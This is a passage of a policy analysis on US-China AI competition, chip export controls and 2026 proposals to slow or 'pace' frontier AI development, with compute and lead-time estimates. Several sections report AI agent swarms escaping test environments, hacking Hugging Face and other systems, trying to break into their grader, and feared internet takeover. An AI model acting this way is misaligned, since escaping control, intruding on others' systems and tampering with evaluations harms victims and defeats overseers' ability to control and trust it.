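By Scott Alexander's conversion, 11 times as much compute gives a lead of 12 to 25 months, almost exactly Anthropic's range. But the present advantage of seven to nine times has given the United States a smaller lead than the conversion predicts, presumably because following takes less compute than leading. Tighter chip controls alone would therefore probably not produce the lead that Anthropic describes. The United States would also have to remove most of China's advantage as a follower, which is much harder because some of that advantage comes from published research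 and from seeing what works.

Moonshot's own expectations are better evidence that chips matter. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the company, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all access to overseas computing power. If releases came once a year and each brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would advance at half its former speed. Starting six months behind, it would be 12 months behind after a year and 18 months behind after two, which is within Anthropic's range for 2028.

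That is close to a worst case for Moonshot. The sources are anonymous and described a complete loss of access, but the rule allows licenses. Moonshot could also find other chips over time, so the shortage might delay one model by six months without slowing every later one. Larger companies such as Alibaba may cope better. Ahmed's forecast of a gap of up to nine months seems more likely for 2027.

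The delays at Z.AI, another Chinese developer, show how hard it is to separate the causes. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. One person told The Business Times that the chip rule could now delay the model until early 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, with only 750 billion parameters, and said a new design made it as good as models three or four times larger.

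### Why the gap narrowed while controls tightened

The obvious objection to the controls is that Chinese models got closer to American ones while the controls were supposed to be holding them back. According to a 2026 Stanford study quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". AISI's estimates are less dramatic but also show the gap shrinking between 2025 and mid-2026.

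Nobody knows how large the gap would be if China could have bought any chip it wanted. It might have disappeared completely. But the gap has narrowed even with the controls, so they have not been enough to widen it so far.

Smuggling weakens the controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

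The controls also act slowly. Chips bought before a ban keep working for years, and companies release a model months after they start training it. Until the remote-access rule of November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips they couldn't buy. That rule came too late to affect K3.1 Pro or any other model behind the current estimates of the gap. The difference in compute has also grown quickly, since OpenAI had only about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2023. A Chinese company with enough chips to keep up with the models of 2024 may not have enough for those of 2027.

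The most important reason is that losing chips limits how many AI systems a country can run more than it limits how good its best model is. With half as many chips, a country can run half as many copies of a given model. But if progress rises with the logarithm of compute, as Alexander assumes, the same loss sets its best model back by only a few months. The table assumes that training, experiments and serving customers all lose the same share of compute.

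| Share of compute China loses | Delay to its best model | Copies of a given model it can run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 weeks to 1 month | 90% as many |
| One third | 2 to 4 months | 67% as many |
| Half | 4 to 7 months | 50% as many |
| 90% | 12 to 24 months | 10% as many |

The one-third row shows roughly what would happen if China lost all its smuggled chips. Its best model would arrive two to four months later, which would be hard to distinguish from the normal variation in release dates. But China would also lose a third of its capacity to use AI in offices, laboratories and military planning. Chinese companies would cut everything else before their most important training runs, so the delay to their best models would probably be even shorter than the table suggests.

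So the controls could be working well even though Chinese models have stayed close on benchmarks. The controls are much better at limiting how much AI China can use than at stopping it from building one very capable system. That helps against domination by a hostile state, which would probably need millions of AI workers. It helps less if one Chinese model could escape control, or if Moonshot published the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The distinction may matter less once AI systems do most AI research, because a country that can run more of them would then also improve its best model faster. Parrack's case that a slowdown is feasible relies on this effect.

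Critics of the controls also warn that denying China foreign chips encourages it to make its own. Anthropic correctly replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chipmaking before 2022, but the controls gave Huawei a large group of customers with no better supplier, which subsidies had not done. Beijing valued this enough to discourage purchases of the H200 when Washington allowed them. The controls have probably made China's chip industry grow faster, but from such a low level that China will have less compute for at least the rest of this decade.

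### Saving the lead or spending it

The remote access rule could also speed up American developers. The Business Times reported that after the rule came out, data centres in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October. If American companies rent this capacity for research, dangerous capabilities could arrive slightly sooner, so controls without a slowdown may leave the world with less time to prepare.

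In its paper, Anthropic calls for the lead to keep growing so that democracies can set the rules for AI and deter attacks. It does not propose using the lead for a slowdown, but it does expect a larger lead to make safety easier, because companies in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. That argument is reasonable, but less pressure from China does not remove the pressure that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google put on each other. A country that slows down also gives up some of the lead it wanted for deterrence, since it can't spend six months of its lead on safety research and still keep them as a military advantage.

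The controls' effect on a possible agreement with China is also disputed. Anthropic thinks Beijing will be most willing to talk about safety when it is well behind and Washington has more to offer. The United States could, for example, offer to sell China more chips in return for limits it could verify. Chinese companies certainly want the chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at one who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". But the Chinese government's response to the H200 suggests it might prefer to protect Huawei.

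Beijing may also see any joint slowdown as an attempt to make its disadvantage permanent. If both countries stopped for a year, China would end the year as far behind as it began. Chinese leaders would find that harder to accept with an 18-month gap than with a three-month one, particularly if they thought the United States had created the gap deliberately. But a country with little chance of winning has more to gain from an agreement that stops the leader. Tighter controls could therefore make Beijing more or less willing to agree, and its response may depend on whether it expects Huawei to catch up.

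The United States can use the longer lead to slow its own AI development without China's consent, but only if the controls last. Parrack lists their failure during a slowdown among the main objections to the idea. They could fail because of smuggling or because Washington changes its policy. The Trump administration blocked the H20 and allowed it again within about three months, and it could relax the remote access rule just as quickly. Chinese developers could then use more chips to catch up while American developers were still holding back.

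## Two calls to slow the frontier: the 2023 letter and the 2026 pacing plan

Export controls gain time only if American developers use some of their longer lead to slow down. AI researchers and executives have made two prominent appeals for a slowdown, the first in March 2023 and the second between July and November 2026. Opponents answered both by pointing to competition with China. But AI changed so much between the two appeals that developers could do far more with six extra months in 2026 than in 2023.

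### The 2023 pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model, on March 14, 2023. About two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules with independent experts. They wanted the pause to include "all key actors" and to be verifiable by outsiders, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

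Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had led a government commission on AI and national security, told an Australian newspaper that he opposed the pause because "it will simply benefit China". He wanted the industry to agree on guardrails instead. Amodei made a similar argument to Congress that year.

Schmidt was only partly right. Chinese developers did not match GPT-4 on most public tests until 2024, about a year or more after its release. If the gap was 12 months and there was no spillover, a six-month American pause would have let China gain ground but left the United States six months ahead. The signatories wanted Chinese developers to pause too but had no way to make them, and Schmidt could reasonably assume that those developers would refuse.

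No pause followed. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, that month, and Google and Anthropic carried on building larger models. OpenAI might have complied for several months without changing its plans much. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, though it was still building on GPT-4.

### How much time a pause really gains

Another objection to the letter was that the progress held back by a pause would arrive all at once when the pause ended. Suppose a company's compute doubles every six months and its largest training run so far used 100 units. Under the letter's terms, it could train nothing larger for six months, but it could keep buying chips. In month 6 it would start training a 200-unit model, just as it would have without the pause. The pause would have prevented only the models in between, and researchers' lost chance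 to study those could make the 200-unit model more dangerous.

The example assumes that nothing else depends on the missing models. If the company earns less because it has nothing better to sell, it might have only 150 units in month 6. At the same rate of growth, it would need another 2.5 months to reach 200. Its engineers might also need two months of medium-sized runs to find faults that appear only at larger scale. They could do some of these runs while waiting for chips, so the 200-unit model would come between 2.5 and 4.5 months late. The company would then have recovered between a quarter and about three-fifths of the lost time.

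How much of the delay developers could make up after a pause depends on which work is paused. The 2023 letter covered only the largest training runs, so researchers could have spent the six months testing ideas on small models, then used the best ones in large runs afterwards. A pause on all AI research would leave less room to catch up, but it would be much harder to verify.

A recent estimate suggests that the overhang can be very large. In November 2026, Anthropic announced voluntary steps that included delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while its other research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect, and Lifland (2026) reports the results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which means that more than 90% of the six weeks would be recovered,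 although Lifland thinks the model's estimate of the postponement is slightly too low. The same delay would probably have postponed these capabilities by longer in 2023, when larger pretraining runs accounted for more of the progress and AI systems did little research themselves.

### From the employees' statement to Amodei's essay

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a much more cautious statement than the 2023 letter. They wrote that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI research. These tools were meant to make a slowdown possible later, but the signatories did not call for one. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the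 statement. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also signed, later put the number of signatories at about 1,337.

"Pacing" would also let progress continue, unlike a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, a signatory, who envisions a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. The signatories are mainly concerned about the acceleration that might come once AI systems do the research. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, also quoted there, expects that full automation could produce a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours, when such leaps had been taking three to six months. If that is even roughly right, a pacing rule could give up years of potential progress and still leave AI advancing faster than it did in 2026.

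That July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their models had escaped control in similar ways.

On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the OpenAI incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He proposed three steps:

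1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside specialists, such as METR's staff, nearly the same access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
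3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Parekh (2026) summarizes the details in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Amodei prefers capability checkpoints for the second step. For example, a company whose model could break out of common test environments would have to show that the model was safe before releasing it. Competitors that agree to slow down together might break antitrust law, so he suggests a waiver. With China, he thinks a ban on using AI for biological weapons is feasible, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement is barely possible, and a full pause is unlikely any time soon.

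Altman agreed the same day. He wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk replied, "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft were also supportive, but Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

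### What the extra time is for

Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense", because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much from them about preventing such behavior. Current models do misbehave in these ways. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The public would also have longer to decide how to use AI.

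Mowshowitz quotes a more specific list from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July statement. It includes better methods for seeing what happens inside a model, stronger ways to control models that might misbehave, detailed outside investigations of individual incidents, much more automated alignment research, and preparation for biological attacks.

The Hugging Face incident supports Amodei's argument. Researchers can study how the agents came to cooperate and test whether a change in training prevents it, which nobody could have done with GPT-4. But governments could have started on other items on Thomas's list in 2023, such as independent auditors and defenses against biological attack, without better models or a pause. They could also have started on the tools for controlling the pace of AI that the July signatories said the world still lacks. Amodei's argument is therefore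 stronger against the pause than against preparing for one.

If more capable models teach researchers more, a slowdown in 2027 would be more useful than one in 2026, and one in 2028 more useful still, which leaves open when to stop waiting. The case for slowing down now therefore depends on the danger being close. For that, it relies heavily on Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months, which he admits is a worry rather than a calculation.

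### Five principles for a law

In June 2026, Amodei had already called for mandatory testing of frontier models, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). At the end of November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a broader law with five principles. The table gives their main requirements, partly from the passages that Lifland quotes.

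| Principle | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Let government agencies or licensed outside groups test their frontier models |
| Embedded evaluators | Give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have |
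| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models |
| Pacing | Hold back models that pass certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match |

The government would also have the power to block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

The first three principles would mostly produce information, and like SB 53 they would probably slow developers little. The speed limit matters more to the argument about competition with China because its purpose is delay. It would also give Congress a workable way to restrict recursive self-improvement without banning all use of AI in research. Engineers could keep using older models to write code and run experiments, but the newest model could not help build its successor for two or three months, while people examined it.

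Lifland calculates that such a rule, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The second delay is longer because each new generation has to wait before it can help build the next. These are medians with very wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement. If it didn't, a company could avoid the wait by splitting one large advance into several modest ones.

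Even five months is less than half of the year Amodei hopes to gain. The fifth principle could add much more, since a company would have to hold back a model until it made the model safe, and nobody can say in advance how long that would take. The AI Futures Project would rather limit how much compute companies use for AI research, which would slow them whether or not regulators could agree that a particular model was dangerous.

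Amodei has changed his mind a little about such limits. According to Parekh, the September essay described limits on using AI internally for AI research as easier to evade than capability checkpoints. The waiting period is one such limit. It might work if embedded evaluators could see which model the engineers were using, so the third principle is partly there to enforce the fourth.

### Washington's response

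Republican leaders did not welcome the September essay. Speaker Johnson rejected a moratorium because of China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. Amodei agreed with Bessent in the essay, so they disagreed about how much the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

On September 29, President Trump hosted the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'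 Safety Accord*) and leaves open the possibility of future laws.

The accord adopted something like the first of Amodei's three steps. None of the controls described in these reports limits how fast companies may improve their models. Trump backed building more data centres on the same day, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Amodei called the accord "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and Basu thought he considered the job done.

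Congress had passed none of the mandatory bills by early December. The FRONTIER Act, the Senate draft and the proposed bans on recursive self-improvement each contain some of what Amodei wants, but they have different sponsors. Amodei forecasts that the dangerous swarm will appear between March and September 2027. The new Congress, which first meets in January, would have to act unusually fast to have a law in force by then.

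The November essay also takes a position on preemption that will make compromise harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei saying that a federal law should mostly be a floor, with states free to go further. Amodei also opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Many Republicans want a federal law mainly because it would override state laws, so a law like this would give them little of what they want.

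### Does the plan keep the race going?

Amodei has accepted much of the argument from China for years. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he agreed that China would "just jump ahead" if American laws slowed developers down, calling the objection "absolutely correct". His solution is to keep the lead large and then use it. The September essay argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China, which is the limit in the delay model when the spillover share is zero. To protect that lead, Amodei wants much the same measures against chip exports and distillation as those in Anthropic's *2028*. According to Mowshowitz, the November essay backs three bills for this purpose and argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

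The American lead is probably too short for the year or two that Amodei wants. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic estimates the lead at six to nine months, or about 18 months if Chinese companies could not distill American models. Starting from a nine-month lead, the United States stays ahead after a 12-month slowdown only if the spillover share is above 0.25, and after a 24-month slowdown only if it is above 0.62. Amodei's claim that pacing need not sacrifice the American lead therefore holds for a slowdown of a few months. For two years, it would hold only if China also slowed down, or if controls were much tighter and China continued to depend on American work.

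Lifland makes a related objection from the opposite side to Schmidt's. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, adds that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

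Other critics reject the premise of a race. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds a contradiction in the September essay. Amodei describes AI as something that might escape human control when he discusses safety, but as an obedient weapon that lets Beijing dominate the democracies when he discusses China. Bauschard also asks what the lead consists of. A better model does not produce drones without factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers, and China is strong in many of these.

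The charge of contradiction is weaker than it looks. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that Chinese projects would risk losing control and that, even if they avoided it, they could dominate democracies militarily. A person can consistently fear both outcomes without knowing which is more likely. But the two fears call for different policies. Amodei's rule that democracies should never slow by more than their lead makes sense only if falling behind is at least as bad as moving too fast.

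Bauschard's question about the lead is harder to answer. Amodei needs to explain how a few months' advantage in models would become military domination before the other side caught up. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* similarly criticizes *2028* for assuming that the next two years will decide the competition. That assumption may be right if AI research becomes fully automated.

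A very large American lead might also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects if it thought American companies were about to reach human-level AI. This is a serious objection to seeking the largest possible lead, but a weaker one to the slowdown, which would use up some of that lead.

### Who gains from pacing

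Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic. The company already does much of the testing and auditing that it wants the government to require of everyone. It was winning the commercial race when he called for a slowdown, and it kept preparing for its stock-market flotation. In 2023, Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and a pause would have kept it there. The technical argument for waiting until 2026 may be correct, but by then a slowdown also suited Anthropic's commercial interests.

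Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, also believes that Amodei is sincere and that a slowdown would suit the frontier companies. Thompson uses "overhang" for the problems that build up when models improve faster than the businesses around them can adapt. Slower improvement would give OpenAI and Anthropic time to deal with them.

Whether the plan favors large companies depends on which part of it becomes law. Audits and evaluators have fixed costs, which are harder for a company with little revenue to cover. The waiting period would most slow a company whose newest model does a lot of its research, while a smaller competitor below the frontier would lose nothing and could catch up. Amodei's defense of state laws and liability also exposes Anthropic to costs that an industry-friendly bill would remove. But if all the frontier companies slowed down equally, Anthropic would keep its place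 among them.

Karpf is more persuasive about the evaluators. Karpf expects evaluators who earn a fraction of what Anthropic's engineers earn to end up applying for jobs at the company, and compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors, while Anthropic could withdraw the evaluators' access.

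Some of Anthropic's terms guard against this. Parekh reports that evaluators can publish without the company's editorial control, apart from security, legal, commercial and confidentiality redactions, and can say publicly when a redaction mattered. The government would require such access under the November principles. That would answer Karpf's point about legal force, but someone other than the companies would still have to pay the evaluators.

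### What the companies have slowed

OpenAI has slowed down most visibly. In August it judged that Astra, its next major model, had reached the "critical" level in its safety rules, and restricted access to the model. In 2025 it had promised to halt development at that level until strong safeguards were in place. Senator Sanders wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, demanding that they honor such promises by pausing. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI was deliberately slowing development but did not want an extended pause, and that Altman still intended to release Astra soon. In September the company delayed the launch to strengthen its safeguards, and Altman told employees that it was considering a wider slowdown. It has since released Astra. OpenAI also postponed its initial public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu, while reportedly seeking at least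 $30 billion from private investors.

The government caused another delay in June when it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh. But delaying a release does not stop the developer from using the model in its own research.

Anthropic's main new commitment is to try the waiting period, set at 14 days. Lifland estimates that keeping to it while AI research became automated would delay full automation by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. That is far more than the two or three days gained by postponing a pretraining run for six weeks, because the 14-day wait restricts the research itself.

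Together, these steps have probably delayed dangerous capabilities by a few weeks at most. Anthropic has explained why it won't simply stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company's statement that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. He thinks the situation is now so dangerous that nobody should do capabilities research at a frontier company, and that each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to stop.

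The spread of outside evaluators gives Irving some support. Anthropic committed to them on its own, within a day Altman promised to do the same, and 17 days later they were in the White House accord. But accepting evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with losing research time. The 14-day wait is a better test of whether competitors will follow, because a company that adopts it gives up two weeks of help from its best model.

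## Forethought's estimate: how much of its lead could the US spend?

Anthropic's 14-day wait uses up very little of the American lead over China. In October 2026, Parrack examined how a much larger slowdown would affect US national security, assuming that slowing down is good for safety. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute companies use for it, while those companies keep selling AI.

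Parrack concludes that the US can probably slow AI R&D without losing its lead, because its real advantage is a lead of several years in compute, not the few months by which its models are ahead. In the newsletter version, *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026), Parrack credits earlier work for this idea, including that of the researcher Lennart Heim. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim compared China to a manufacturer competing against a rival with ten factories. The smaller company can still make a good product, but it makes fewer units and can't try out as many new products.

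### From 3.5 times the compute to twice the speed

Parrack estimates that the US has nine times as much compute as China. The leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as the leading Chinese company, presumably because more large companies share the American total.

Having 3.5 times as many chips does not make research 3.5 times as fast. Some experiments can't begin until others have finished, and extra researchers, whether people or AI systems, end up repeating each other's work or trying less promising ideas. Parrack estimates that the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese company with equally capable AI. That is close to the square root of 3.5, which is 1.87. The general relation is

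research speed ratio = (compute ratio)^a,

where a describes how well research can be split up. If a were 1, doubling the compute would double the speed. At 0.5, it takes four times the compute to double the speed.

The exponent is the least certain number in the analysis. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that growth in compute drove most of the increase in the length of tasks AI can do. It estimates that if compute grew as slowly as OpenAI was then projecting, AI would manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggested. The trend has sped up since then, so the dates are of little use. The paper supports the view that progress depends heavily on compute, but it can't show how much faster a country with more compute would advance once AI systems do most of the research.

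If 0.5 is correct, the American company has two attractive options. It could cut its research compute to 29% of the present amount and still match the Chinese company's research speed. A year's worth of progress at its present pace would then take about 22 months. Or it could cut its research compute to 57%, which would still be twice what the Chinese company uses, and progress about 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese company. A year's worth of progress would then take 16 months, and in theory the American lead would still grow.

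*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a cap of about this size. In its example, the cap reduces the share of a company's compute used to make models more capable from 66% to 20%. The company would log every job on its chips, label each as capabilities work or other work, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. If the company had 3.5 times its rival's compute, and the rival used two-thirds of its own for capabilities work, the cap would leave the company doing almost exactly as much capabilities work as the rival.

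Forethought estimates that a tighter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the rapid acceleration of AI research by about a year. Under the square-root relation, the American company would then do research about 11% more slowly than the Chinese one and lose little more than a month of its lead each year.

### Seventeen times as many AI workers

Parrack also has a fallback argument in case research doesn't speed up. If the two countries' models were about equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many of them as China, in offices, laboratories and the military. Parrack thinks that would be enough to assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else.

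The US advantage in deployment could be larger than nine to one. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China puts 0.5 units into research and the United States matches that, China has 0.5 left for deployment and the United States has 8.5, so the United States can deploy 17 times as much AI.

The deployment ratio rises as China puts more of its compute into research, because that leaves less for deployment. If China put only a quarter of its compute into research, the ratio would be about 12. So the American advantage looks greatest when China is trying hardest to build a better model, and a large ratio is reassuring only while Chinese models are no better than American ones.

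The table shows how the results change if the national advantage is smaller or the return to compute is weaker. It assumes the leading company's advantage shrinks in proportion to the country's, and that China puts half its compute into research.

| US compute relative to China's | Leading US company relative to its counterpart | Research speed ratio if a = 0.5 | Research speed ratio if a = 0.3 | Deployment ratio after matching China's research |
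|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 17 |
| 7 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 13 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 5 |

The deployment advantage is fairly robust, since even at five to one the United States could deploy nine times as much AI as China. The research advantage is more fragile. At five to one, the leading American company has slightly less than twice its Chinese counterpart's compute, so it could no longer use twice as much for research even if it stopped serving customers. If the two countries were level and China had nothing to copy, the Americans would need about seven months to rebuild a six-month lead with the numbers in the top row, 15 months at five to one, and 27 months if a were also only 0.3.

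A low exponent also makes a compute cap less useful for safety, because if extra chips add little to research speed, taking them away doesn't slow research much. With an exponent of 0.3 and a national ratio of nine to one, cutting an American company's research compute to its Chinese counterpart's level would make a year's progress take about 17 months instead of 22.

### Why hasn't the lead grown already?

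AISI's estimates show American companies' lead over Chinese ones shrinking through 2025 and holding roughly steady in the second half of 2026. If American companies did research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should be growing by nearly 11 months every year. The record looks more like the fixed lead of about 6 to 13 months that 3.5 times the compute is worth by Scott Alexander's conversion.

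Parrack can reply that AI has only recently become good enough at research for chips to do the work of researchers, so the effect may not have shown up yet. Chinese companies may instead be making up the difference by learning from American ones. If so, matching China's research compute would not be enough to keep the lead.

Suppose a Chinese company would move at speed 1 on its own and the American company moves at 1.9. If the gap between them is steady, the Chinese company must also be moving at 1.9, and the extra 0.9 comes from following the American company. If the American company then slows its research to speed 1 while the Chinese company continues at 1.9, a six-month lead disappears in about 13 months. The world gains six months, the same as in the delay model with no spillover.

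Parrack's case is stronger once the Chinese company has caught up. With nobody left to follow, it slows to speed 1. The two companies could then stay level indefinitely, and each further year at that speed would delay dangerous capabilities by nearly six months more. The American company would still be using most of its chips for other things and could return them to research if it needed to. The US government could therefore sustain a slowdown of about a year at most if it insists on keeping its lead, but a much longer one if it is content to be level with China. Parrack's argument about deployment matters because it gives Washington a reason to accept being level.

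AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a little more optimistic that China would catch up slowly. It puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up even if American developers stopped completely, because so much Chinese progress comes from American models and algorithms. For a six-month lead, this implies a spillover share of 0.5. The group still thinks a US-only slowdown can gain at most about a year.

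### Would a steadier pace cost anything?

Parrack also suggests that slowing down might not cause any delay overall, because racing causes accidents that set companies back. By October, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by between weeks and months. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German software wiki to use as a message board, used access keys they found online to take Census data, and got into a parks app run by an Australian state. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of such activity. Rao (2026) summarizes a similar view as "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

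The time lost to accidents could justify a small slowdown. If a company loses two months a year to accidents, it would make as much progress at 83% of its top speed with no accidents. But avoiding accidents could not make up for a cut to about half speed, which matching China's research would require. Some of OpenAI's lost time was a delay to a release, during which research could continue. It also isn't clear that a slower company would have fewer accidents, unless it used the time to build better test environments and watch its agents more closely.

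The argument is also in tension with the reason for slowing down, since a steadier pace that gets American companies to dangerous capabilities just as soon gives safety researchers no extra time. Such a pace would still be worth having, because fewer agents would break into other people's computers along the way and no one could object that it helped China.

### Security as a condition for slowing

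Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can wipe out much of it overnight by stealing model weights or research secrets, or by distilling American models. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND report that found frontier companies were not on track to protect themselves from a nation-state and would probably need government help to do so.

A break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 supports this. Harjas (2026) reports in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a cybersecurity start-up called Hacktron took control of two employee accounts, reached OpenAI's internal code, and proposed a harmless change to prove it had been there. If a start-up can do that, a foreign intelligence service probably can too. Harjas thinks the worst theft would be of an automated researcher better than any human, because the United States would then have no lead left to use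 for safety.

Slowing down could therefore leave the United States further ahead than racing would. Suppose a company that races would build an automated researcher six months before China, but there is a 50% chance that China steals the model immediately. The company's average lead is then three months. If it instead gives up two months of its lead to improve security, and this reduces the chance of theft to 10%, its average lead is 3.6 months. AI Futures Project similarly thinks that slowing capabilities while "sprinting to increase security" might leave the United States with a larger lead once AI systems are superhuman.

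But the extra time helps only if the companies use it for security, and competition gives them little reason to do that. A slowdown also gives spies longer to steal the models that already exist. The fifth principle in Amodei's November essay deals with this better than a simple cap on compute, because it would require companies to hold back a more capable model until their security was good enough for it.

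Model weights are probably easier to protect than the ideas behind them. A large model's weights take up so much storage that a company can limit how much data leaves its network and notice when someone tries to copy them. But a researcher can remember a new training method and take it elsewhere, so China could keep learning some of these methods even if AI companies improved their computer security.

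Even after a complete theft, the United States would still have its chips. China would have to run the stolen AI researcher on about a ninth as much compute, so under the square-root relation, American companies could still do research nearly twice as fast. If Parrack is right about compute, Harjas's worst case is therefore less final.

### Countries have compute, but companies do the research

The nine-to-one ratio compares the two countries' total compute, but no American company can use all of the country's chips. Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its compute and the United States can't. China's estimated total was about 1.6 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If both had used all their compute for research, a single Chinese national project could have done research about 27% faster than OpenAI.

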